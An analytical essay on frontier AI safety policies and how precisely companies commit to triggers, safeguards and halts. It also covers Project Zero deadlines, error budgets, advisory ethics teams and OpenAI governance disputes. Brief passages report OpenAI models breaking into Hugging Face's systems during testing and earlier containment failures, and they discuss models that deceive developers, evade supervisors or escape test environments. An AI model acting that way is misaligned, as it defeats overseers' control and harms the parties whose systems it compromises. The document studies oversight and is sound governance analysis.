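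| Outcome | Before February 2015 | February 2015 to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws with a 90-day deadline | 204 | 1,927 |
| Fixed within 90 days | 169 (83%) | 1,629 (85%) |
| Fixed in the grace period | Not available | 238 (12%) |
| Published without a patch | 35 (17%) | 60 (3%) |

The share that missed the deadline fell from 17 to 3 per cent, but nearly all of the improvement came from the extra fortnight, as companies were hardly more likely to finish within 90 days. Some companies needed the fortnight only because of harmless timing, such as a monthly update due two days after the deadline. Even so, a company measuring its own compliance could produce the same improvement by changing what counts as on time.

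Google made full exceptions to the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, and those 10 came from about five episodes. The longest extension was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design that no ordinary software patch could remove. Four of the ten cases concerned flaws that attackers were already using. The limit for these was 7 days and the extensions ran from 23 to 101 days, so Project Zero's largest exceptions, relative to the original deadline, were to its strictest rule. It did publish the list of exceptions, so anyone can check it.

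Both publicity and a fixed date seem to have been necessary to make companies act. Under the older arrangement, companies faced some threat of eventual publication but had no fixed date, and repairs dragged on. In 2020 the team kept the 90-day deadline but stopped publishing earlier when a patch came early. It hoped that companies would then finish patches sooner to give users time to install them. Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how quickly companies produced patches. They apparently responded to the deadline much more than to the subtler incentive to finish before it.

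Willis also wrote that Project Zero would probably shorten its deadline from 90 days to 84 in 2022. The team held other companies to an exact deadline for five years but never carried out its own plan to shorten it. In July 2025 it kept the 90 days and tried more publicity instead. Willis (2025) announced that the team would reveal the existence of each report within about a week, with the affected product and the expiry date but no technical details.

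AI then forced Project Zero to change its policy. The team had begun to find several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and attackers could work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. In November 2026 Silvanovich announced that the team would end the grace period and publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it. The deadline would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. A few exceptions remain, including flaws already under attack, which have their own rules, and rare hardware cases.

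The new policy also removes the need for Project Zero and the company to agree on whether a flaw is "fixed". That question had caused a lot of correspondence, and it is hard to settle when, for example, the company has temporarily switched off part of the software. Project Zero now goes only by the date, which is about the most recognisable cue an if-then plan could have and which a computer can apply. However, it will publish some unfixed flaws that it would once have held back. Without a grace period since 2015, and if companies had worked no faster, it would have published 298 flaws without a patch instead of 60.

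The team used to argue that this does little harm, because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes considerable skill and work. That argument is weaker now, for the same reason that the deadline is shorter. Silvanovich decided against cutting the deadline immediately, partly because attackers would have learned of flaws before they were fixed, while companies were still improving their repair processes.

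Companies raised two other objections. They might give up on a deadline they had no chance of meeting, and a strict deadline would push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others. Project Zero acknowledges that some companies already prioritise its reports at the expense of those without a deadline, the diversion of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted. The team responds that more researchers should set deadlines. That would restore some balance between reported flaws, but it would do nothing for work that doesn't start with a report, such as redesigning old software to contain fewer flaws.

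### Error budgets

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use a trigger that counts failures and stops releases when there have been too many. Beyer, Jones and colleagues describe it in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The managers of a service first choose a target, such as being available 99.9 per cent of the time. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, the amount of failure the service may have. Over 30 days it comes to

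30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 43.2 minutes

Suppose a faulty release takes the service down for 25 minutes on the 3rd of a 30-day month. The team has 18.2 minutes of its 43.2-minute budget left and may keep releasing. On the 12th, another fault takes the service down for 20 minutes, which exceeds the budget by 1.8 minutes. Releases then stop until the total for the previous 30 days is back under 43.2 minutes, which happens about three weeks later, when the first outage drops out of the count. Teams can also count failed requests instead of minutes, in which case a service that handles a million requests may fail 1,000 of them.

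A model policy in Google's *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) specifies details that safety mandates often omit. It measures the error budget over four weeks and exempts urgent fixes and security repairs from the automatic stop. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget requires a written investigation. If a company-wide network failure caused the outage, the team may continue working on new features instead of switching to reliability. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or the required action.

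The budget restrains reviewers as well as developers. While some of it remains, an engineer who dislikes a release has no general right to block it on grounds of reliability. The simple stopping rule in the earlier example did not entitle a team that passed the test to go ahead. The budget also gives developers a reason to be careful, because a careless release today uses up minutes they may want next week. Publicity plays little part, and the authority to enforce the stop comes from managers who agreed to it before they knew which launch it would delay.

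It is much less clear how often they keep that agreement. Google's books explain and recommend the method, but they don't report how many budgets were spent, releases stopped or exceptions granted, so its results can't be compared with Project Zero's record or the federal repair times. It is reasonable to let the chief technology officer settle disputes, but the officer could come to grant exceptions routinely.

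The easiest way to avoid the stop is to choose a lower target. At 99.5 per cent, the budget grows to 216 minutes, and both outages in the example fit inside it with 171 minutes to spare. That may be the right decision for a service whose users hardly notice a short interruption. A team can also reclassify failures so that they don't count. The model policy addresses this by requiring more reliability work when miscategorised errors have hidden a missed target. Availability is also a narrow proxy, since a service that leaked every customer's records without going offline would still have all 43.2 minutes left.

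## What AI companies' safety policies commit them to

When an AI company writes a frontier safety policy, it chooses the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. Google's reliability engineers have similar freedom when they choose an availability target, but they can measure outages in minutes. An AI company has to describe abilities that models may not have shown yet and safeguards that may not exist yet. Comparing the text of the policies shows how much each company decided in advance, but not whether its staff follow them.

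### The origin of if-then commitments

METR proposed in 2023 that AI companies publish what they would do if their models reached dangerous levels of ability, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, generalised the idea in his 2024 essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it delays releasing or developing the model if they aren't ready. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a promise, because it requires little of the company until a model has that ability. For the same reason, a company can make the promise without having thought hard about keeping it.

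*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that four more joined later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, reports that six of these companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a policy. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a policy.

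### Twelve policies against 65 criteria

Stelling and her colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve published policies on 65 weighted criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent. Firm promises, such as "we will", scored higher than discretionary ones, such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

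Their ideal policy measures how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work. If the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a set level too, and the company pauses if they can't.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI scored 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18. The table gives the median for each part of the policies and the score of an imaginary company that copied the best existing text on every criterion.

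| Part of the policy | Median | Best existing text combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: which dangers to look for | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: thresholds and acceptable risk | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Most of what makes a trigger specific is in the analysis part, where even the combined best texts do badly. Companies described dangerous abilities in phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". Several did describe the severe harms. For example, Meta listed the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, and xAI set a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. But none stated what probability of severe harm it would accept, which a company has to decide to know when to stop.

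Safeguards were vaguer still. Stelling and colleagues suggested, as an example of a measurable requirement, that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to trick a model past its refusals should succeed. No policy contained anything like it. Such a number would also need careful choosing. If each attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, a person who makes 100 of them gets through at least once with a probability of

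1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Almost every company scored zero on finding kinds of danger that nobody had listed. Their policies are therefore weak on the dangers that a fixed list of triggers misses, which a broader mandate is needed to cover.

Aviation and nuclear power developed their rules over decades, partly by learning from accidents, so a low score against their standards may mainly reflect how new AI risk management is. Stelling and colleagues accept this and call their benchmark aspirational. The combined score of 51 per cent is a fairer comparison because reaching it requires only text that some AI company has already published. Low scores also combine what companies don't know how to do with what they have chosen not to do. Appointing an executive responsible for risk requires no new science, yet only Anthropic documented such a position. Setting an acceptable probability of catastrophe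 is much harder, and companies can reasonably say they don't know how to do it.

Other weaknesses of the scores are harder to answer. The scores measure documents rather than conduct, so a company can do badly because it publishes little, or well because its policy is well drafted, however careful it is. Conduct can differ from what a policy suggests, as when xAI released its Grok 4 model without the test report its policy had led people to expect. SaferAI also helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write the policy that came third. And because policies lose marks by design for leaving room for judgement, the scores can't show whether judgement would have worked better.

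### Promises to stop

The most demanding promise in these policies is to halt development. METR found conditions for doing so in the policies of eight companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Naver, Amazon and xAI state conditions only for halting a release. This count does not distinguish firm orders from loose intentions.

Stelling and colleagues graded the strength of the promises, and the highest score was 50 per cent, which four companies received. OpenAI received it for the phrase "halt further development", but its text doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. Meta's promise depends on a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios, so a second model with the same abilities might not qualify. xAI also received 50 per cent, for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", although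 METR had not counted it among the companies with conditions for halting development. The two groups used different criteria, but it is still a bad sign that careful readers disagree about whether xAI has a stopping rule.

### How OpenAI and Google fill in the parts

In April 2026, Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers the models of its Google DeepMind laboratory. The table compares it with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 on the six parts of specificity.

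| Part | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | High and Critical levels in three areas | Critical levels in four areas, and lower "Tracked" levels in two |
| Evidence | Automated tests, further studies if requested, "holistic judgment" | Early warning tests, expert review, "some level of subjective analysis" |
| Action | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk; a halt at Critical | Safeguards that bring the risk to "an acceptable level" |
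| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Deadline | Before release at High, during development at Critical | Before external release and, for some risks, before high-risk internal use |
| Exceptions | Weaker safeguards after a rival's release, under published conditions | Rivals' models are one factor in the ordinary assessment |

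Both companies describe dangerous abilities in more detail than they describe adequate protection. OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimise a risk when it announced its policy in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy adds some structure. To show that criminals can't misuse a model, for instance, staff can argue that it reliably refuses to help them, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Staff must also choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. But they choose that level for each deployment, when a launch may already be close, and the policy gives no minimum.

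Google's new Tracked Capability Levels cover less severe dangers than its critical levels do. A model reaches the tracked level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". This should make Google act earlier, but it adds another vague boundary, between "significant" and "severe". The tracked level for stealth is better drafted in one respect. It applies when Google "cannot rule out" that a model with certain abilities would significantly undermine human control, so missing evidence leads to more protection.

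Some of Google's thresholds are fairly concrete. One is met when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. A manager could check that against budgets and staff lists. The required response is less firm. Google recommends high security for such a model, but its policy also allows any level the company "otherwise" judges adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models.

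Google also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. If one triggers and Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level, its response may include changing the threshold. This is sensible, since an old test may have become too easy to be informative, but it also lets the company change a threshold simply because a model reached it.

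OpenAI's and Google's policies treat competitors differently. If OpenAI uses its escape clause, it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google can count a rival's poorly protected model as a reason its own release adds little risk, and it doesn't have to announce that it has done so. If several companies reason this way, each can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total risk rises. OpenAI's condition slows this process but doesn't stop it, because a company can be slightly safer than a very careless rival and still be careless.

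### What OpenAI requires, permits and encourages

The verbs in a policy often matter more than its thresholds. Coggins and colleagues examined the verbs in OpenAI's policy in a 2025 paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They pointed out that the policy leaves the chief executive free to deploy models with dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's policy requires every covered model to go through automated tests before release. The results must go to the Safety Advisory Group, and a model at the High level must have safeguards. But the chief executive can accept any remaining risk, so the policy guarantees adequate safeguards only if the board is willing to reverse a decision that weak ones are enough.

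The policy makes many other steps optional. The advisory group "may opt" to ask independent experts about the evidence. Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and when they are "available and feasible". OpenAI warns that the long appendix of possible safeguards is not a definitive list, so an employee can't cite a missing safeguard as a breach.

OpenAI tried to limit arbitrary vetoes by requiring its advisory group to make recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. But it provides no matching protection for a reviewer who recommends something disruptive. Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and decides whom to reappoint, so members who want to stay have a reason not to object too often.

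In the policy's list of changes, OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize safety drills", which are a way to rehearse an if-then plan, in favour of continuous attempts to break its safeguards. Those attempts test the technology but not whether managers know who has to stop the work, which a drill would test. According to Constantin, most of the policy that OpenAI was rewriting in August 2026 dated from December 2023.

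### Flexibility and ranked priorities

Some companies openly defend loose wording. In a passage that METR reproduces, Microsoft explained that it uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the methods for assessing frontier AI are still developing. This is the usual argument for a standard over a rule, and it is fair when a test can go out of date within months. It would be more convincing if Microsoft also said when it expected to know enough to set exact thresholds.

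In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models that takes another approach, ranking priorities to establish which aim takes precedence when two conflict. For example, if human control ranks above finishing a task, a model that can finish only by evading its supervisors must leave the task unfinished. Reaching that answer doesn't require a test score. The ranking is more specific than "be safe and helpful", which doesn't put either aim first.

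But a ranking works only after someone has noticed a conflict. An engineer who believes that a launch poses no threat to human control will go ahead under any ranking, whether the belief is sincere or he has talked himself into it. A ranking also doesn't set how much of one priority to give up for another. Read strictly, it would sacrifice any benefit for the smallest gain in the top priority, which is how the cautious reviewer in the earlier example came to block everything. In practice people will ignore trivial conflicts and will have to decide for themselves which ones are trivial. A code for models governs what a model does during its work, so it can't replace a policy on whether the company should release the model.

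### When the law enforces a company's own words

California's Senate Bill 53 gives these policies legal force but leaves most of their content to the companies. It requires companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. For the smallest company covered, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, so the publicity may worry it more than the fine. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies on safety protocols that developers write themselves.

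The European Union's code of practice requires more precision. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. Including a level not yet reached is a good requirement because it makes a company commit itself before it knows which product the commitment will delay.

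These duties create opposing incentives. A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less, or to word its promises so that nobody can prove it broke them, but having to satisfy a regulator gives it a reason to fill in details it had left out. A company may also drop details without any legal threat. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025, published before SB 53 became law, did not. By then Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking.

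### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of California's approach depended on a few words in OpenAI's policy. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. So far, OpenAI had applied its policy cautiously, choosing more protection when it was in doubt.

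The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It argued that the High level in OpenAI's policy required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers or works against them, and that OpenAI had apparently not put them in place. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the policy. The company said the extra safeguards were needed only when high hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to operate independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also conceded that its wording was "ambiguous".

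The ambiguity comes from a table. In the column of required safeguards, OpenAI lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model at the High level for cybersecurity, with no further condition. The phrase about long-range autonomy is in the neighbouring risk description column. The watchdog's reading fits the requirement as written, but OpenAI's also has some logic, since a safeguard should address the risk listed beside it.

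One of the arguments OpenAI's policy accepts against misalignment is that a model can't carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI could therefore have treated the safeguards as required and then shown that the model lacked this ability. Under its own reading of the policy, it could skip showing this. That exception is large because it depends on long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no robust way to assess, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

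The argument returned in July, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had complied with the same requirement. The policy specified the ability in detail and the action in reasonable detail, but left unclear how the two connected. Testing the policy on a mock case before publication would probably have exposed the problem in an afternoon.

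### Two documents for two audiences

In May 2026, three months after the watchdog's complaint, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company now designates it as its framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. Its stated purpose is to meet "baseline legal requirements". OpenAI (2026) says that the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

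| Matter | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Manipulation of people | Dealt with in other policies | Included, with an "exploratory" approach |
| Highest level of hacking ability | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new attacks alone | The same, almost word for word |
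| Response at that level | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | No deployment unless risk falls to "acceptable levels" |
| Changes to the text | The advisory group recommends and leadership decides | The legal department oversees; the company publishes material changes with reasons within 30 days |

The legal document improves on OpenAI's older policy in some ways. It includes much smaller disasters, covers more kinds of danger and is harder to revise quietly. It also describes levels for loss of control over a model, which the older policy treated mostly as a subject for research. OpenAI seems to have written down more because of outside rules.

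OpenAI's voluntary policy and the legal document it wrote for regulators describe the same hacking ability, but only the voluntary policy explicitly orders a halt to development, the company's most expensive promise. The legal document allows development to continue where the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies a stop where the risk isn't acceptable, but the company decides what is. A regulator might argue that the halt still binds OpenAI because the company wrote that the two documents together describe its practices, but that argument would be easier to make if the legal document also included the halt.

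The EU's demand for measurable levels also had a limited effect. OpenAI calls its levels for hacking "measurable thresholds", but the middle one depends on "substantial capability uplift" to small organisations and gives no figure for "substantial". This looks like the compliance in form that Meyer and Rowan describe.

Anthropic had also published a separate compliance document, in December 2025, and Stelling and colleagues judged its voluntary policy to be the more comprehensive of the two. Two leading companies therefore keep their fullest commitments outside the documents they wrote to comply with the law. This suggests that legal exposure leads to wider coverage and better records but weaker promises to stop. However, two companies are a small sample, and neither has shown that fear of fines was the reason. Legal departments may simply prefer to restate what the statute requires.

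OpenAI can write precisely about legal duties when it wants to. The Hugging Face break-in fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August the company asked for the law to make developers monitor their models for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition is clear enough for an engineer to apply during an incident, but it would not cover a model that escaped its test environment and spent a week on the open internet without threatening anyone's confidential data. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who suspected that tougher rules would also hinder OpenAI's competitors.

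## Interviews and case reports from AI companies: broad missions and advisory teams

Few outsiders have watched an AI company apply its safety policy. The closest substitute for direct observation is a series of interviews with "responsible AI" staff, who review products for problems such as biased or unexplainable decisions. These staff usually have a broad mission and only advisory authority. Most work on ordinary products, so their experience is better evidence about advisory teams in general than about the catastrophic risks that frontier safety policies cover. Evidence about the frontier companies comes mainly from a few public disputes.

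### Advisory staff and product launches

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019, using snowball sampling, in which participants recommend others. Eleven did responsible-AI work voluntarily on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Many were unsure who was responsible for what. One recalled the question "Whose job is this?" coming up when a topic was new. Several said colleagues listened to them because they were senior, and others relied on personal relationships to get anything done. Their employers mostly acted after bad publicity or out of fear of it.

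For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people through a list of professionals, referrals and LinkedIn, and interviewed 25. Many of the others declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The ethics staff interviewed found their colleagues mostly friendly, but they had no authority to require changes, and product teams often consulted them only after training a model, shortly before launch. A former engineer said that no vice president would support a team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch". These accounts fit the prediction that advisory reviewers lose more often as deadlines approach.

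One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed his company's fairness team, because a small team could not keep auditing every product. His concern about the workload was reasonable. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Objecting could be risky for staff. One man who had started the ethics work at his company left because he expected to become the whistle-blower if a problem appeared near a launch, and he had no protection. Reorganisations also broke up the relationships staff depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

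These teams had no veto, so they could hardly veto products arbitrarily, but their influence was still uneven. According to Ali and colleagues, ethics staff worked closely with product teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. A vague advisory mandate can therefore produce noise as well as neglect, because the same hazard can lead to changes in one product and none in another, depending on who manages it.

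Some engineers wanted more specific instructions. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach: "Is it 80%? 85%?" The staff often had no answer. A number would have given the engineers a target, but they might have misused it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify their model.

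Vague roles did help some people. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, most people with official responsible-AI jobs said they benefited from being able to shape their own work. The study also cites research by Bamberger and Mulligan on corporate privacy, which found that ambiguous outside expectations made companies rely on their privacy professionals' judgement and gave those professionals more power. An ambiguous law can strengthen the employee who interprets it because the company has to satisfy someone outside, which it doesn't have to do when the ambiguity is in one of its own values.

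At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups asked for a veto that nobody could overrule, available to people at many levels of an organisation. The participants were self-selected and already interested in responsible AI. Their proposal would deal with neglect, but giving a veto to many people who don't bear the losses from a cancelled product would also be likely to produce arbitrary refusals.

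### More formal roles, and templates that staff ignored

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of responsible-AI work in industry, published up to August 2025. More than 120 mentioned that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 reported that the available guidance was too abstract to apply. These are counts of papers, not companies. The counts include the study by Rakova and colleagues, so the review is only partly independent confirmation of that study. Interviews were the main method, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

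The review also found progress. Studies published since 2023 describe more specialist jobs, internal audits and compulsory checklists, and some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation. Staff often persuaded executives to fund the work by citing existing or expected regulation.

Clearer procedures did not always change what people did. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and talking to staff at one technology organisation. Its governance team had written templates that broke responsible AI (RAI) work into steps, but data scientists largely ignored them. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in the templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. A developer said she would use them only if they became compulsory.

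The researchers then tried to increase motivation by giving 29 practitioners stories about harms that AI products might cause. Those who read surprising and severe stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read ordinary ones. The experiment was small and did not measure whether products became safer, but the result is consistent with research on if-then plans, which work poorly when people care little about the goal.

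Lack of time is another obstacle. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study of one startup, seven of eight workshop participants agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time and resources. The company's governance officer had fitted the workshop into an already scheduled strategy meeting. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports resistance and inertia, based on interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what it will do wrong. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience.

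A formal role offers little protection if executives can abolish it. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) notes that several companies dissolved or sharply cut their ethics and trust-and-safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023.

These findings may not apply to frontier companies. The employers in the study by Ali and colleagues had roughly 6,000 staff or more, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had at the time. A small company whose founders talk constantly about AI risk might listen more, but it might also have stronger commercial reasons not to.

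### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had a broad mandate and, on paper, strong powers. It controlled the company through a non-profit whose duty was to its mission of benefiting humanity, and it could dismiss the chief executive. Fortune (2023) reported that the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and had hindered their work.

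The board gave the public no examples. Good Morning America's *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (2024) describes how the unexplained dismissal set off an employee revolt. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest, and most of the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, said he regretted his part in it. Within five days the company agreed to reinstate Altman under a mostly new board.

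Helen Toner, another of the directors who removed Altman, said on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. That month she and Tasha McCauley, also a former director, argued in The Economist that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, responded by pointing to an outside review.

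The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary published by OpenAI, the review found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately. It also found that the board had dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The directors had acted quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, made a full inquiry or let Altman respond. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

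The review was not fully independent of the people who benefited from Altman's return. Taylor and Larry Summers, both new directors, oversaw it and chose the firm (OpenAI, 2023). OODA Loop (2024) reports that the company released only a summary, and quotes Taylor as saying that the old board had "acted in good faith". The findings in the old board's favour are easier to trust, since the new directors had little reason to want them.

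Toner's account and the review conflict less than they seem. A board can stop trusting what a chief executive tells it about safety procedures without believing that any particular product is dangerous. If that happened, the dismissal was connected to the board's ability to oversee safety but was not a veto of a risky launch.

The dismissal does resemble an arbitrary veto in one respect. Two boards with the same mission judged the same man's conduct, and the first removed him while the second expressed full confidence in him. But the second board also had to consider the risk that the company would lose most of its staff, so it was not deciding quite the same case. "Arbitrary" therefore seems too strong. The dismissal was a legitimate use of discretion, but the first board carried it out badly and could not enforce it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority, but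 employees and investors had much of the real authority because they could take their work and money elsewhere.

WilmerHale's two conclusions are compatible because a duty to humanity doesn't specify when a chief executive must be dismissed. A narrower provision might have helped, such as one calling for an outside inquiry within 30 days if the board found that management had misinformed it about a safety review. That would have given the directors an option short of dismissal and some evidence to show the staff, though the staff could still have left.

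### The safety committee's power over releases

OpenAI later gave part of the board's task to a Safety and Security Committee. The Decoder reported that after the committee conducted a 90-day review in 2024, it gained the power, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company addressed security concerns. Altman had left the committee by then, which was widely seen as making it more independent. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

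The committee's formal powers became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments the state obtained in return for not objecting. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". On safety and security issues, directors of the for-profit company must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

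This resembles the mixed design in the earlier theoretical example, in which a trigger sets the minimum and a reviewer can go further. But the listed commitments do not require the committee to name the danger that the tests missed. The rule about stockholders is meant to correct unequal stakes by requiring directors to disregard one of the losses from a delay. It will be hard to enforce, because directors can also cite the mission as a reason not to delay.

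In November 2025, Kolter cited confidentiality and would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release (Fortune, 2025). He later answered the question under oath in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Other models were late because the committee had asked for more information. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

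This is important evidence that AI companies don't always ignore broad mandates. It comes from the committee's own chair, but he gave it in court, and the campaign that publicised it had no reason to flatter OpenAI. The public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or what danger it was worried about. The delays could have prevented serious harm or been minor ones that management was happy to grant.

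The committee's ability to investigate is also in doubt. In an interview reported by Fortune, Kolter described its remit as "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not publicly defined the scope of "safety and security", the members serve part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. Four part-time directors with such a wide remit must get most of their information from the managers they oversee. It is not publicly known whether anyone told them about the earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models before the Hugging Face break-in.

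### An unapproved test and an unfulfilled promise

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before either company released them. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model. After the article was published, it reversed the denial and said that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It acknowledged that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, but said that they received approval later.

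The instruction to get approval first was fairly specific, so vague wording can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps someone at Microsoft thought a small test did not count as a release. The company's mistaken first answer also suggests that its spokesman could not easily find out what it had tested. A board with the same difficulty depends on product teams to come forward, and it will find it much easier to approve a test after the fact than to refuse. The tests were small, which limited the possible harm but did not show that the model was safe.

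OpenAI's promise of computing power was vague even though it included a number. In July 2023 the company said that a new team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and that over the next four years it would dedicate to this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date. In May 2024 the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that share and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike resigned that month and said publicly that his team had been struggling for computing power. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

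Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. Its promise then meant 20 units over four years. The company could have provided 5 units a year, or nothing for three years and all 20 in the last. Less than a year in, a manager could refuse every request and still claim that the promise was on schedule. The promised 20 units would also become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew, falling to 2 per cent if the total rose to 1,000 units.

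In its public promise, the company named no executive responsible for handing over the computing power and set no consequence for failing to do so. A quarterly minimum, with one person responsible for meeting it, would have exposed a shortfall within months. It would also have been less flexible, which is a drawback because a new team may not yet have enough useful experiments to run. The company could have allowed for that by letting only the team, not the managers competing with it for computing power, postpone the team's share.

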